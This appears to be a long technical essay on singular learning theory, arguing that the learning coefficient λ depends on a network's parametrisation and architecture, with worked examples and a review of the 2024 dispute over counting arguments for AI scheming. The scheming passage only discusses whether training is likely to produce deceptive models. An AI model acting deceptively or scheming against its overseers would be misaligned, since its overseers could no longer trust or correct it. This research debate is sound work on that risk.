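Graziani shows how powers of a weight arise in a fairly ordinary design, which answers the possible objection that nobody builds a network with a weight to the ninth power. A network with one hidden unit multiplies its input x by a weight a, applies an activation function, and multiplies the result by a weight b. If the activation function raises its input to the power r, with r at least 2, the output is b·a^r·x^r. The activation function raises a to the power r along with x, so the design repeats the weight even if nobody chose to repeat it.

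Graziani's network can express the same functions as a one-weight network with output c·x^r. λ is 1/2 for every function in both networks, except that the zero function has λ = 1/(2r) in Graziani's. With flat priors between −1 and 1, the one-weight network puts 1% of its prior on functions with c within 0.01 of zero. Graziani's network puts 19% there for r = 2 and 32% for r = 3.

Graziani's general results also limit the objection. In networks of any depth and width whose activation functions are powers, λ is half the dimension of the function class for almost every function the network can compute. The dimension is the number of independent directions in which the function can vary. It does not depend on the parametrisation, so two such networks with the same function class have the same λ for almost every function. The values can differ only where the map from weights to functions loses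 rank in at least one of the networks, so that small changes in the weights no longer move the function in all the available directions.

These exceptions come from the map, not the shape of the function class. The multiples of x^r form a straight line, on which zero is not a special point, yet λ is lower there. Graziani also found the opposite case, in which a function lies at a singular point of the function class but has the ordinary λ. So we can't pick out the special functions in a set and expect them to have a lower λ in every architecture.

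The exceptions are thin sets, but they often contain the functions people care about, such as the zero function or functions that a smaller network could compute. And with finite data, learning behaves much the same for functions close to an exception as for the exception itself, as in the network with the cubed weight.

Linear networks give an example without powers. Suppose the function class is all linear maps from two inputs to two outputs. Ordinary regression represents such a map by a 2×2 matrix C with four weights, so λ = 2 for every map. A two-layer network with two hidden units represents the same map as a product AB of two 2×2 matrices, with eight weights in total.

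Let the true map be zero. The network can compute it by setting all four weights of B to zero, which takes four conditions, but three are enough. A can erase one direction, which takes one condition (its determinant must be zero), and both columns of B can point along that direction, which takes one condition for each column. Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, quotes a theorem of Watanabe's that bounds λ by half the number of such conditions, so λ is at most 3/2.

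Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe found the exact values for all two-layer linear networks in 2005, and their formula gives 3/2 here. Kurumadani (2026) states the formula for d inputs, d hidden units and d outputs in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*. When the true map is zero and d is even, λ = 3d²/8, compared with d²/2 for ordinary regression. For d = 100, these values are 3,750 and 5,000.

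A third hidden unit adds no new functions to the 2×2 case, but it changes λ again. Making the product zero now takes at least four conditions, and Aoyagi and Watanabe's formula gives λ = 2 for three or more hidden units. So among the two-layer networks wide enough to express every 2×2 map, only the one with two hidden units gives the zero map a lower λ than ordinary regression does.

The advantage disappears when the true map has full rank. Liu and Suzuki find λ = 6 for a network with three inputs, three hidden units and four outputs when the true map has rank 3. Ordinary regression with twelve weights has the same λ.

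Drton and Plummer explain in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) that the learning coefficient λ is awkward to use because it depends on both the rank that the model allows and the true rank, which statisticians are trying to find out. With three inputs and five outputs, the zero map has a λ of 3/2, 3 or 9/2 in a network with one, two or three hidden units, compared with 15/2 in ordinary regression. Of these networks, only the one with three hidden units can express every linear map.

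With nonlinear activation functions, changing the width usually changes the function class, so the comparison is between different networks that compute the same function. Kurumadani gives a formula that bounds λ in networks with one hidden layer. For a single input, it agrees with Aoyagi's exact values. For one input, one output and a true function of zero, Kurumadani explains the formula as a rule for counting terms in the activation function's power series. The rule counts each term once, starting with the lowest degree, until the degrees add up to the number of hidden units. If the last term would exceed that number, the rule counts only the fraction that fits. The total count is 2λ.

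The series for the activation function tanh has only odd terms, which require 1, 3, 5 and so on hidden units. Nine hidden units cover exactly the first three terms, so λ = 3/2. The function e^x − 1 has terms of every degree, which require 1, 2, 3 and so on units. Nine units then cover three terms and three quarters of a fourth, so λ = 15/8.

| Hidden units | λ of the zero function with tanh | λ of the zero function with e^x − 1 | Half the number of weights |
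|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.17 | 4 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 1.88 | 9 |
| 100 | 5 | 6.82 | 100 |

For the zero function, the values for the two activation functions are both far below half the number of weights, and much closer to each other than to that figure. This is some evidence against reading too much into the objection. But at 100 units the two values differ by about 1.8, which, ignoring the smaller terms, changes the probability of a million observations by a factor of about 10¹¹.

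Depth can have a larger effect when a network reuses its weights. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, studied networks that apply the same 2×2 matrix in every layer and square the values between layers. Two parameters determine the matrix. When both are zero, the network computes the zero function, and the learning coefficient λ is 3/4 with one layer, 1/4 with two, 3/28 with three, 1/20 with four and 3/124 with five.

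Each squaring doubles the number of times the earlier layers enter the output, so the matrix enters 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 times, and λ is 3/4 divided by that number. The deeper networks compute polynomials of higher degree, so this is again one function in several classes. Even so, λ falls by a factor of 31 while the number of parameters stays at two.

### The same data and different predictions

In most of these examples, the data eventually determine one function, and λ affects only how quickly the learner finds it. The objection matters more when several functions fit the data perfectly and the learner has to choose between them. A model with two possible inputs, 1 and 2, can show this.

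Suppose a model outputs f(1) = s·b for input 1 and f(2) = b for input 2, where b lies between −1 and 1 and s between 0 and 1. All the training data concern input 1, where the true output is 0, and the observations have normal noise of variance 1. What should the learner predict for input 2?

There are two ways to fit the data perfectly. If s = 0, then f(1) is zero whatever b is, so f(2) can be anything. If b = 0, then f(2) is zero too.

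Now take two networks, each with two weights and a flat prior over them. The first has weights a and b, and computes s = a². The second has weights u and v, and computes s = u and b = v³. The weights a and u lie between 0 and 1, and b and v between −1 and 1. In each network, exactly one setting of the weights gives each pair (s, b), so both networks express the same functions and neither has surplus weights.

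To find λ we can use the rule by which Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues define it. If the error near a solution is a product of powers of the weights, up to a factor that stays away from zero, and so is the prior density, then each weight that is zero at the solution gives the ratio

(h + 1)/k

where k is its power in the error and h its power in the density. λ is the smallest of these ratios. (In harder cases one first has to find coordinates in which the error has this form.) With a flat prior h = 0, so the ratio is 1/k.

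In the network with s = a², the error is (a²b)² = a⁴b². The learning coefficient λ is 1/4 where a = 0 and b ≠ 0, and 1/2 where b = 0 and a ≠ 0. The posterior therefore concentrates where a = 0, which means s = 0, and does not determine f(2).

In the network with b = v³, the error is (uv³)² = u²v⁶. The learning coefficient λ is 1/2 where u = 0 and v ≠ 0, and 1/6 where v = 0 and u ≠ 0. The posterior concentrates where λ is smaller, at v = 0, so b = 0 and the learner predicts that f(2) = 0.

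The table below gives the probability each learner assigns to f(2) being within 0.1 of zero, assuming the observations at input 1 average exactly zero. The last row is for a third learner with flat priors on s and b themselves.

| Network | λ where s = 0 | λ where b = 0 | No data | 10,000 observations | 1,000,000 observations | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = a², b | 1/4 | 1/2 | 10% | 27% | 30% | 32% |
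| s = u, b = v³ | 1/2 | 1/6 | 46% | 93% | 99% | 100% |
| s, b | 1/2 | 1/2 | 10% | 56% | 69% | 100% |

The learner with s = a² never becomes sure about f(2). Its probability shifts somewhat towards values of f(2) near zero, because a larger b requires a smaller a, but in the limit it still assigns 29% to values above 0.5 or below −0.5. The learner with b = v³ is nearly certain about f(2) after a million observations, none of which concerned input 2.

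The third learner isn't neutral. Its two values of λ are equal, and it drifts towards b = 0 only because the point where the two sets of solutions cross has a logarithmic advantage. It would need more than 10¹⁹ observations to reach 90% for b = 0. Its flat prior on s and b is another choice of coordinates.

Switching to different positive priors doesn't settle the disagreement. Every positive prior on u and v leads to the prediction that f(2) = 0 in the limit, but no positive prior on a and b does. So neither learner's conclusion depends on which positive prior it uses. A person who knows only the data and the function class, and who insists on a positive prior, can't work out what to predict for input 2 until someone chooses which weights parametrize the functions.

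The example depends on the true value of f(1) being zero, in which case each map has zero derivative at some solution. If the true value is 0.5 instead, f(2) must be between 0.5 and 1, and λ is 1/2 at every solution in both networks. With unlimited data, the posterior mean of f(2) is about 0.74 for the learner with s = a² and about 0.70 for the learner with b = v³. The two parametrisations still imply different priors on functions, but the difference no longer grows with the data and has little practical effect.

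The example was also built to produce a disagreement. It proves that parametrisations with opposite preferences exist for the same functions, so no general theorem about positive priors can rule them out. The networks people train may not differ nearly as much. Skalse conceded the same about his polynomial, which he called artificial and cherry-picked. He thinks that a low λ almost certainly does go with simplicity in neural networks, and claims only that this is an additional fact about their parameter-function maps. Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland, who work on singular learning theory, replied under his post that λ was always a relative measure and that its relation to the architecture may itself be informative. Researchers would have to measure how much two designs that someone would actually train disagree about the same function.

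## The reply that practice fixes the architecture

A natural reply is that nobody picks an architecture the way a Bayesian picks a prior. A uniform prior over functions represents someone's ignorance, whereas a network's architecture is a fact about how its developers built it. So is the initialisation, the random draw that sets the weights before training starts. Bertrand's problem has an answer once we know how someone draws the chord, and on this view we can similarly work out what a network will probably learn once we know its architecture and initialisation.

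The reply also helps with the choice of coordinates. Two people who put flat priors on the slope c and on its cube root u could not settle who was right about λ. Suppose, though, that a developer's program draws u from a Gaussian distribution and the network then cubes it. This draw has a smooth, positive density in u but not in c, so the zero function has λ = 1/6 in that network. The value 1/2 is correct for a different network, whose parameter is c itself.

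### Counting functions or counting weights

The reply draws largely on a dispute from early 2024. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attacked Carlsmith's counting argument for scheming by constructing a parallel argument with a false conclusion. Its premise is that a network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new inputs, whereas a network that overfits, meaning that it fits the training data and fails elsewhere, can do almost anything on them. The false conclusion is that we should expect training to produce an overfitting network, because there are "more" of them.

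They worked this out for a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, which makes about 10^430,100,828 possible functions. About 10^430,096,561 of these fit all 992 training problems. The share of those that also get more than half of the test problems right was too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Yet the networks in the original experiment, by Caballero and colleagues, did generalise. The parallel argument also implies that larger networks should generalise worse, because they can express more functions, but in practice wider networks usually do better.

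Networks can express the bad functions, which fit the training data but fail on new examples. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for failing on held-out examples. The resulting networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the test set. Their weights were usually quite close to those that ordinary training finds.

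Belrose and Pope blamed the principle of indifference itself. Evan Hubinger, who defends some counting arguments for scheming, replied in the comments that they should have counted programs or weights instead of functions. In his example, a learner sees some points on a line. Only one function continues the line, while a great many memorise the points and do something else in between. But many different programs compute the line, including ones with extra bits that do nothing. The same goes for weights, since simple functions took up far more of weight space than complicated ones in experiments by Valle Pérez and colleagues. Counting weights therefore doesn't predict overfitting the way counting functions does.

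Hubinger said he would happily run counting arguments over the actual parameter space of neural networks, but he didn't think anyone understood it well enough. He usually reasons about a simpler stand-in, such as a prior that favours fast programs. Another commenter, whose view is very close to the reply considered here, thought that the correct version uses the distribution from which developers draw the initial weights, and that this isn't a counting argument at all because it doesn't rely on indifference. A critic of Hubinger's pointed out that theorists can already describe the distribution of functions that a very wide network computes at random initialisation, called the neural network Gaussian process, and asked for a counting argument based on it. Hubinger liked the idea, but said that getting from such low-level properties to something like deception would be tricky.

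Two later statements support the same conclusion. *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) argues that "random" means nothing until one knows the structure of the sampling process, and encourages debate about the processes that select AI systems. Murfet, in episode 31 of the podcast AXRP (2024), thought both sides of the 2024 dispute were partly right. In his view, researchers know little about which functions training favors, so a story about what it favors can justify experiments but not confident conclusions.

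Only Murfet among these people argues for using λ, and they disagree about much else. But together their remarks make a reasonable case that the measure should come from how people make networks.

### What developers build

If practice fixes the architecture, we should be able to look it up. We can do this for models whose weights are publicly available. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* catalogues their designs, including the following from October and November 2026.

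| Model | How it combines information from different words | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 69 layers of delta attention, 24 of sparse attention | 16 of 896 experts per word, plus 2 shared |
| GLM-5.4 | sparse latent attention | 28 of its 78 layers run twice |
| Tencent Hy4 | sparse latent attention | 8 of 256 experts per word, plus 1 shared |
| Inkling 2 Mini | mostly attention to the last 1,024 words | 12 of its 24 layers run three times |
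| Olala v1.0 Mini | 29 Mamba-3 layers, 7 attention layers | 6 of 256 experts per word, plus 1 shared |
| Domyn Edge | 24 layers with a 1,024-word window, 12 with the full text | one matrix for reading words in and writing them out |

Attention lets the model draw on earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) when it processes a new one. Sparse attention draws on only some of them, typically about 2,000. Delta attention and Mamba, a state-space layer, instead keep a fixed-size running summary of the earlier tokens. A mixture of experts contains many small sub-networks, and a router picks a few for each token.

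Nearly all of these features alter the parameter-function map. The same weights give a different function if a layer covers the full text instead of the last 1,024 words. Latent attention compresses some of its information and expands it again, so it uses a product of two matrices where an older design had a single matrix. We saw with linear networks that this can lower the λ of some functions. One exception is the small extra network that comes with Hy4, which drafts several words ahead to speed up the main network without altering the function it computes.

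Routers can violate a condition of Watanabe's theorem, which requires the error to be an analytic function of the weights. If a router picks the eight best-scoring experts, a small change in the weights can reorder the scores and switch the experts, and the error can then jump. Sparse attention makes the same kind of selection. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover most of the models in the table. One can still compute a local λ around weights where no scores are tied, because a small enough change there doesn't alter the selection.

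In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka was surprised by how similar the models of 2024 and 2025 still were to GPT-2, from 2019, and wondered whether developers were only refining the same basic design. But Skalse, in the discussion of *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, thought it fairly likely that differences like the one between transformers and LSTMs, an older recurrent design, could greatly affect whether a model learns goal-directed behaviour. Architectures that look similar in a diagram may still favour different functions, so only measurements could settle how much the differences matter.

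The variety doesn't undermine the reply if the question is about one particular model. GLM-5.4 has one design, whatever Tencent does. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a harder case. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) describes how its developer, Moonshot, released Kimi K3 in July and K3.1 Pro in November, with a different kind of attention in 24 of the 93 layers. Moonshot converted those layers and trained the existing model further instead of starting again from random weights, so training set the weights partly under one parameter-function map and partly under another. We can still compute λ for the final map, but "the architecture that produced this model" no longer refers to a single architecture.

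### Different coordinates for one model

Developers who agree on the model can still train it in different coordinates. The most common example is probably the low-rank adapter, or LoRA. Full fine-tuning adjusts every entry of a weight matrix. With an adapter, the developer freezes the matrix, adds to it the product BA of a tall, narrow matrix B and a short, wide matrix A, and trains only A and B. The width of B is the adapter's rank. Raschka's *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* mentions BTL-3, a rank-32 adapter that specialises a 27-billion-parameter model for coding and tool use.

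For example, full fine-tuning of a single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million free weights. If the learner observes the outputs with noise, as in ordinary regression, λ is half that number, 500,000, whatever weight change best fits the data.

The learning coefficient λ of a rank-one adapter is easy to work out by hand. The adapter changes the weights by the product of B, a column of 1,000 numbers, and A, a row of 1,000. If the best fit to the data requires no change, either B or A must be zero. That puts 1,000 conditions on the numbers, and λ is half of that, 500. If the best fit requires a rank-one change, neither can be zero. Doubling B and halving A leaves the product the same, so only 1,999 of the 2,000 dimensions affect it, and λ = 999.5.

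For higher ranks we can use Aoyagi and Watanabe's formula for two-layer linear networks, since an adapter is such a network added to a fixed matrix.

| Rank of the change the data call for | λ with full fine-tuning | λ with a rank-32 adapter | λ with a rank-1,000 adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 15,872 | 375,000 |
| 16 | 500,000 | 23,712 | 378,968 |
| 32 | 500,000 | 31,488 | 382,872 |

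The rank-32 adapter has far lower values mainly because it can express far fewer changes. The last column isolates the effect of the coordinates, because an adapter of rank 1,000, though impractical, can express every change that full fine-tuning can. It still gives a lower λ to changes of low rank. In a real network, the error depends on each layer in a more complicated way, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect.

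Appealing to the initialisation again does not help much with adapters. Developers usually start with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so that the adapter does nothing at first. Taken literally as a prior, this draw rules out every change to the model. Full fine-tuning has the same problem, because it starts from a single setting of the weights, the pretrained one. A Bayesian account of fine-tuning therefore needs a prior that nobody draws from. Practice still suggests using the numbers that the training program adjusts as coordinates for that prior. This is a reasonable convention, but no random process singles those coordinates out.

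Weight normalisation can have a much larger effect. In this method, the developer writes a unit's list of weights w as a length g times a direction v/|v|, and trains g and v. Both versions can express the same functions. If the unit has 1,000 inputs and plain weights, it outputs zero for every input only if all 1,000 weights are zero, so the zero function has λ = 500. With normalised weights, it does so whenever g = 0. The error is then g² up to a constant factor, and λ = 1/2. For every other function, λ is 500 in both versions.

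Other kinds of normalisation don't change λ. If a later layer rescales the unit's output to a fixed size, the length of w has no effect on the function, so holding that length constant only removes a direction in which the function doesn't change. Raschka's gallery includes a research model from November 2026 whose optimiser constrains the size of the weights. One would need to know what the following layers do to tell whether this constraint affects λ.

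Developers also tie weights, which means using the same weights in more than one place. Domyn Edge shares weights between its input and output matrices, and GLM-5.4 and Inkling 2 Mini run the same layers repeatedly. Running a one-weight linear layer three times gives the network with the cubed weight, so that network is less artificial than it looked. Its zero function has λ = 1/6, compared with 1/2 for three layers with separate weights.

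This doesn't carry over directly to the looped models of 2026, because they have residual connections, which add a layer's result to its input. Three passes through a one-weight residual layer give (1 + w)³x. At w = 0 the layer returns its input unchanged. The cube changes at a nonzero rate there, so λ = 1/2, as it would be with separate weights. λ now takes the low value of 1/6 at w = −1, where the layer outputs zero for every input, which is unlikely to be useful in the middle of a language model. So tying weights can change λ a great deal, but the rest of the design determines which function has its λ changed.

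### Architectures chosen for their test scores

Developers try many designs and keep those that work. Nanbeige 4.2, for example, runs a stack of 22 layers twice. According to Raschka, its developers reported that two passes gave the best trade-off, while further passes brought barely any gains and made training much slower. In reading notes on Kimi Linear, an earlier model with delta attention, jianyuh (2025) describes comparisons of several kinds of attention under identical training recipes. Delta attention handled palindromes and recall tasks perfectly at lengths up to 2,048 tokens, while the Mamba-2 design failed at them.

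This strengthens the reply somewhat. If a design has survived many such comparisons, its parameter-function map probably favours functions like the ones people want it to learn. Belrose and Pope similarly say that deep learning would not be economically useful if it weren't strongly biased towards the generalisations humans want. The selection even extends to the initialisation. They claim that wider networks never generalise worse, but add in a footnote that this holds under a particular rule for scaling the initial weights and the learning rate with the width.

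Murfet gave a more exact version in his discussion with Skalse. Suppose we idealise the practice of machine learning as choosing the model with the lowest test error after a fixed amount of training, and suppose training resembles Bayesian learning. The expected test error is then about

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

where L₀ is roughly the loss at the solution and ν, the singular fluctuation, is another coefficient from Watanabe's theory. Choosing by test error therefore favours architectures in which L₀, λ and ν are all small for the data people test on. Murfet did not claim to know why neural networks achieve this.

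But the λ in this formula concerns the test data, and functions that agree on the test data can still differ elsewhere. In the model with two possible inputs, suppose engineers compare the network with s = a² and the one with b = v³, and all their training and test data concern input 1, where the true output is 0. The networks' values of λ are 1/4 and 1/6, so the one with b = v³ has an expected error about a third lower, and the engineers choose it. But that network also comes to assign a probability near 1 to f(2) = 0. If f(2) is really 0.5, the engineers have chosen the network that gives more probability to the wrong value.

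Something like this happens in practice. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay recalls an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of to get the coin. Tests on such levels could not have revealed the difference between these two behaviors. Moving the coin to random places in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem, but only someone who had thought of the difference would have made that change.

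Test scores are also evidence about inputs a little beyond the exact test set. Belrose and Pope cite work by John Miller and colleagues, who found that performance in training predicts test performance well even when the test data look fairly different. That is a good reason to expect competent behaviour on somewhat unfamiliar inputs, but it tells us less about situations in which nobody has scored the answers.

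### Networks that nobody has built

Most of the arguments that started this dispute are about future systems, whose architectures aren't known. In the discussion of *counting arguments in ai safety*, a commenter proposed one anyway, a GPT-2-style network with a quadrillion layers. He guessed that, of all the weight settings that would make it superintelligent, only a vanishing fraction would make it friendly. The post's author thought this a more reasonable starting point than a purely abstract model of intelligence, but compared it to counting DNA sequences. Perhaps only a vanishing fraction of the sequences that could produce an organism as clever as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution still produces legs because it doesn't draw sequences at random.

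No one is likely to build that network either. GPT-2 had no router, no looped layers and no delta attention, and Moonshot replaced the attention in about a quarter of Kimi K3's layers in just over three months. The basic design of stacked layers has lasted much longer, so a forecast for the next year or two need not be a wild guess. But we have seen that λ can depend on details as small as whether a length has its own weight.

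Belrose and Pope expect that future systems won't have a separate "goal slot" whose contents one could swap without changing the rest of the system, because training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from reusable modules. It is sensible to predict what engineers will build based on what has worked for them, but new evidence could overturn this argument.

Suppose a forecaster thinks engineers are equally likely to build the network with s = a² and the one with b = v³. After a million observations of input 1, these give probabilities of 30% and 99% that f(2) is within 0.1 of zero, so the forecaster should say about 65%. Further observations of input 1 barely help, because the two probabilities only approach 32% and 100%. Learning which network the engineers prefer would help. The even split might come from indifference, but it can also rest on knowledge of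 costs, hardware and past designs, and people can check such forecasts later.

The architecture would not be enough by itself either, because a forecast based on λ requires both the map and the data. In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland points out that one fixed architecture gives completely different models when trained on totally different data sets.

So the reply succeeds for an existing system whose design is known, at least if its weights started from a random draw. The λ of a function in GLM-5.4 is a matter of fact, however hard it may be to calculate. The same is true for a closed model, but outsiders may not have access to that fact. For a system that nobody has built, choosing a measure means forecasting how the system will be engineered, and any probability that rests on that choice can be no more certain than the forecast.

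## The view that dependence on architecture is harmless or informative

Some who accept that λ depends on the architecture think the dependence is harmless. They point out that Kolmogorov complexity, the best-known measure of simplicity, also depends on a choice of machine. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and that length can differ from one machine to another.

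This dependence is limited, because any universal machine can simulate any other. Suppose a 2,000-bit interpreter lets machine B run machine A's programs. Any object's shortest program is then at most 2,000 bits longer on B than on A. If a learner gives each k-bit program a prior probability of about 2^(−k), switching from A to B lowers any object's prior probability by at most a factor of 2^2000. This factor is enormous, but it doesn't grow as data arrive, and 2,000 bits of evidence offset it.

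### A constant for the learning coefficient

In the discussion of *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Jesse Hoogland compared the choice of a model class to the choice of a universal machine. He granted that one can engineer a model class to shift every solution's λ up or down, but said that only the differences between solutions are interesting. He then offered what he called a wild conjecture about the coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ of the same true distribution in two model classes. For some monotonic function f and constant c, f(λ₁) and f(λ₂) should both lie between −c and c.

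Skalse asked whether this might be trivially true. If the weights stay within a bounded region, λ has a smallest and a largest value in each class, so such bounds exist even if the two classes are unrelated. Hoogland suggested requiring f to range over all the real numbers. That doesn't help for a fixed pair of networks, because f is still finite at the smallest and largest λ, and its values at every other λ lie between those two.

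A more informative version would use one constant for networks of every size, but earlier examples rule out the obvious candidates. One example compares λ for the zero map in ordinary regression and in a two-layer linear network with equal numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs. The difference grows without limit as the networks get larger, although the ratio stays close to 3/4. With weight normalisation, the ratio also grows, in proportion to the number of inputs to the unit.

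Switching universal machines changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, the length of an interpreter, but even a small, fixed difference in λ between two architectures changes the free energy by an amount that grows with the data, because λ multiplies log n. The free energies of one function in two architectures stay within a constant of each other as n grows only if the function has exactly the same λ and multiplicity in both. The networks wx and w³x already fail this condition when the true function is zero. An invariance theorem like Kolmogorov's therefore cannot hold for architectures in general, and nobody has proved one for a narrower family that includes the networks people train.

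I think the comparison between choosing an architecture and choosing a universal machine is misplaced. Choosing a universal machine is like choosing a positive prior, because the effect of either choice eventually stops growing, whereas the effect of choosing an architecture can keep growing indefinitely.

Hoogland fell back on a weaker idea, which he called universality. In physics, very different materials behave alike near a critical point, such as the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism, and their symmetries determine which ones do. He suggested that most details of a network's design might similarly make little difference, as long as the parameter-function map has the right kind of symmetries. His favourite example is a network of rectified linear units that fits a curve with straight pieces. When two neighbouring pieces line up, the breakpoint between them is hidden and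 can move along the line without changing the output. The data determine both the position and the change of slope of a visible breakpoint, so in the simplest case it adds 1 to λ. For a hidden breakpoint, only the change of slope is fixed, at zero, so it adds 1/2. The simpler function therefore has the lower λ in this example, for a reason that applies to many network designs.

Symmetries can't be the whole explanation, though. Neither wx nor w³x has any symmetries, since each line comes from exactly one weight, yet the zero function has a different learning coefficient in each network. Skalse also doubted that most details of the architecture could be ignored. Fully connected networks generalise very differently from convolutional ones, which apply the same small filter at every position of an image, and he attributes this to their parameter-function maps. Hoogland may still be right about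 the networks that people train, but nobody has stated his idea precisely enough to prove it.

### Exchanging programs for networks

*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) attempts to connect networks with programs more precisely, using algorithmic information theory (AIT), the study of program length. It starts with a learner that gives equal prior probability to every program of some fixed length, say 10,000 bits. Suppose an 800-bit program predicts the data well. Adding any 9,200 bits that the machine never uses gives a 10,000-bit program with the same predictions. At least 2^9200 of the 2^10000 programs therefore make these predictions, a share of at least 2^(−800). The flat prior thus favours short programs without any explicit preference for them, much as a flat prior on weights can favour functions that leave some weights unused.

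Running all these programs could take forever, so Bushnaq halts any program that exceeds a fixed limit on time or memory. For every program within the limits, he shows that the learner's total expected error, in bits, is at most the program's total error plus its length. In the example, the learner's total expected error is at most 800 bits more than the short program's total error, regardless of the number of data points. The inputs can come from any source, whereas Watanabe's results assume that all the data come independently from one distribution.

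Changing the machine adds the length of an interpreter to the bound, as with Kolmogorov complexity. It also increases the time and memory a program needs. If the new machine's limits are too tight, the learner can no longer run the good program, and the bound doesn't apply to it.

The bound for networks has a similar form. The learner starts with a flat prior over a bounded region of weight space. We pick some reference weights and a tolerance ε, and call V the share of the region in which the network's log-probabilities stay within ε bits of the reference's on every possible input. After n data points, the learner's total expected error is at most

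(error of the reference weights) + nε + log₂(1/V)

This holds because the weights in this part of the region make up a share V of the prior, and each gives the data at least 2^(−nε) times the probability that the reference does. If V is 2^(−100) for a tolerance of 0.001 bits, the learner's total loss over 10,000 data points exceeds the reference's by at most 100 + 10 = 110 bits.

The term log₂(1/V) replaces program length, but it measures length relative to one architecture. If V shrinks like a power of ε, the best ε is of order 1/n, and the term grows in proportion to log n. The bound for networks therefore contains a coefficient like λ, which depends on the parameter-function map in the same way.

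Bushnaq offers two conjectures that would remove most of this dependence. One is that programs can replace networks. A learner that uses programs would then do as well as a network with any given weights, up to the number of bits needed to specify those weights and describe the architecture to the machine. He guesses that something like this is true, because a computer can simulate any network to any precision.

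The other conjecture is that a network can replace a program, using as many bits as the program contains plus the bits needed to build a universal machine out of weights. Bushnaq thinks this is probably false for networks in general. His definition of a network covers any family of functions with a parameter-function map, including polynomials, and he doubts that a flat prior over polynomials behaves much like one over programs.

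If both conjectures held for two architectures, we could translate a solution from one to the other by first turning it into a program. The translation would add a fixed number of bits, apart from those that depend on the precision. This is close to the theorem required for the comparison with Kolmogorov complexity. Bushnaq tried to prove the second conjecture for transformers that write out intermediate steps, since these can simulate a computer with limited memory. He stored the bits of a program in neurons and switched off the neurons that a short program didn't use by giving them very negative biases. The other weights of a switched-off neuron can vary within limits, but large values would switch it on again.

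This left him with a bound that multiplies the program's length by a factor greater than 1. A factor of 2, for example, would add 800 bits for an 800-bit program and a million bits for a million-bit program, so the overhead would not be constant. He doesn't know whether a cleverer construction would work or whether the architecture needs some further property.

The comment *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes with sth like solomonoff* raises a related difficulty for networks that resemble Boolean circuits more than programs. Different types of circuit and different languages for describing them probably give genuinely different priors. It is also an open problem whether a uniform choice among circuits up to a certain size favours simple functions, as a uniform choice among programs does.

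We can get a constant bound by giving the learner several architectures. If it assigns probability 1/2 to the network wx and 1/2 to w³x, its free energy is at most log 2 above that of either network alone. The zero function then has a λ of 1/6, with at most one bit added to its free energy. But we could also include the network (w³ + 6)x, which gives the line with slope 6 the same λ. If the learner includes every architecture that anyone can describe, then every function with a finite description has an architecture that makes its λ as low as we like, through higher powers of w. The functions then differ mainly in how many bits it takes to describe a suitable architecture, which is Kolmogorov complexity again, and λ contributes almost nothing to the comparison.

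### The cost of refining an almost correct solution

Another view is that λ should depend on the implementation. In his replies to Skalse, Murfet described Kolmogorov complexity as a measure of what is needed for specifying a program on a machine's tape, and λ as a measure of what is needed for "incrementally refining an almost true parameter". He regards Kolmogorov complexity as a kind of absolute measure and λ as relative to the network in which the search takes place.

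For example, suppose the true function is zero and we want to reduce the error from one in a thousand to one in a million. In the network wx, we have to narrow the weight to an interval about 32 times smaller, which takes 5 bits of information. In the network w³x, the interval only has to be about 3.2 times smaller, which takes 1.7 bits. The function and its Kolmogorov complexity are the same in both cases, but improving a nearly right solution takes fewer bits in the second network.

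Murfet concluded that λ is not an intrinsic complexity of the function. He could easily imagine a network in which refining a solution near zero is prohibitively difficult and refining one near x² is easy. Skalse agreed, and said his polynomial example was meant to show this. Another commenter compared λ to the route of a photon, which is locally the fastest through a medium whether or not it is the simplest. Predicting that route is still an achievement, even though it depends on the medium.

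Murfet also separated two questions about generalisation. He thinks singular learning theory comes close to explaining how a model with very many parameters can generalise at all. It does not explain why neural networks in particular generalise well on the data people care about, because nobody yet understands what distinguishes them from other singular models. Skalse replied that he could not have described his own criticism better. By this point they agreed about what λ measures and differed mainly about how useful it is.

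### Programs that survive misreading

Murfet and Troiani develop this view for Turing machines, whose mechanism is fully known. A Turing machine is an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. A table of rules determines what it writes, which internal state it enters and where it moves. A universal machine can run any other Turing machine by reading that machine's table from a description tape.

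In their model the universal machine can misread the table. Each entry becomes a probability distribution over possible values, and the universal machine draws a new sample whenever it reads the entry. These distributions form a continuous space, and the ordinary programs are its corners, where all the probabilities are 0 or 1. Near each corner, the rate at which wrong answers appear as misreadings become more likely determines that program's local λ.

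Two programs for the same function can have different values of λ. Suppose one program reads a stored bit once and outputs it, while another reads the bit three times and outputs the majority. Each reading fails independently with a small probability w, and nothing else can go wrong. The first program gives a wrong answer with probability w. The second does so only when at least two readings fail, which has probability of about 3w². The error that matters for λ behaves like the square of these probabilities, so it is proportional to w² for the first program and w⁴ for the second. Therefore λ is 1/2 for the first program and 1/4 for the second, and a Bayesian learner increasingly favours the majority vote as data accumulate.

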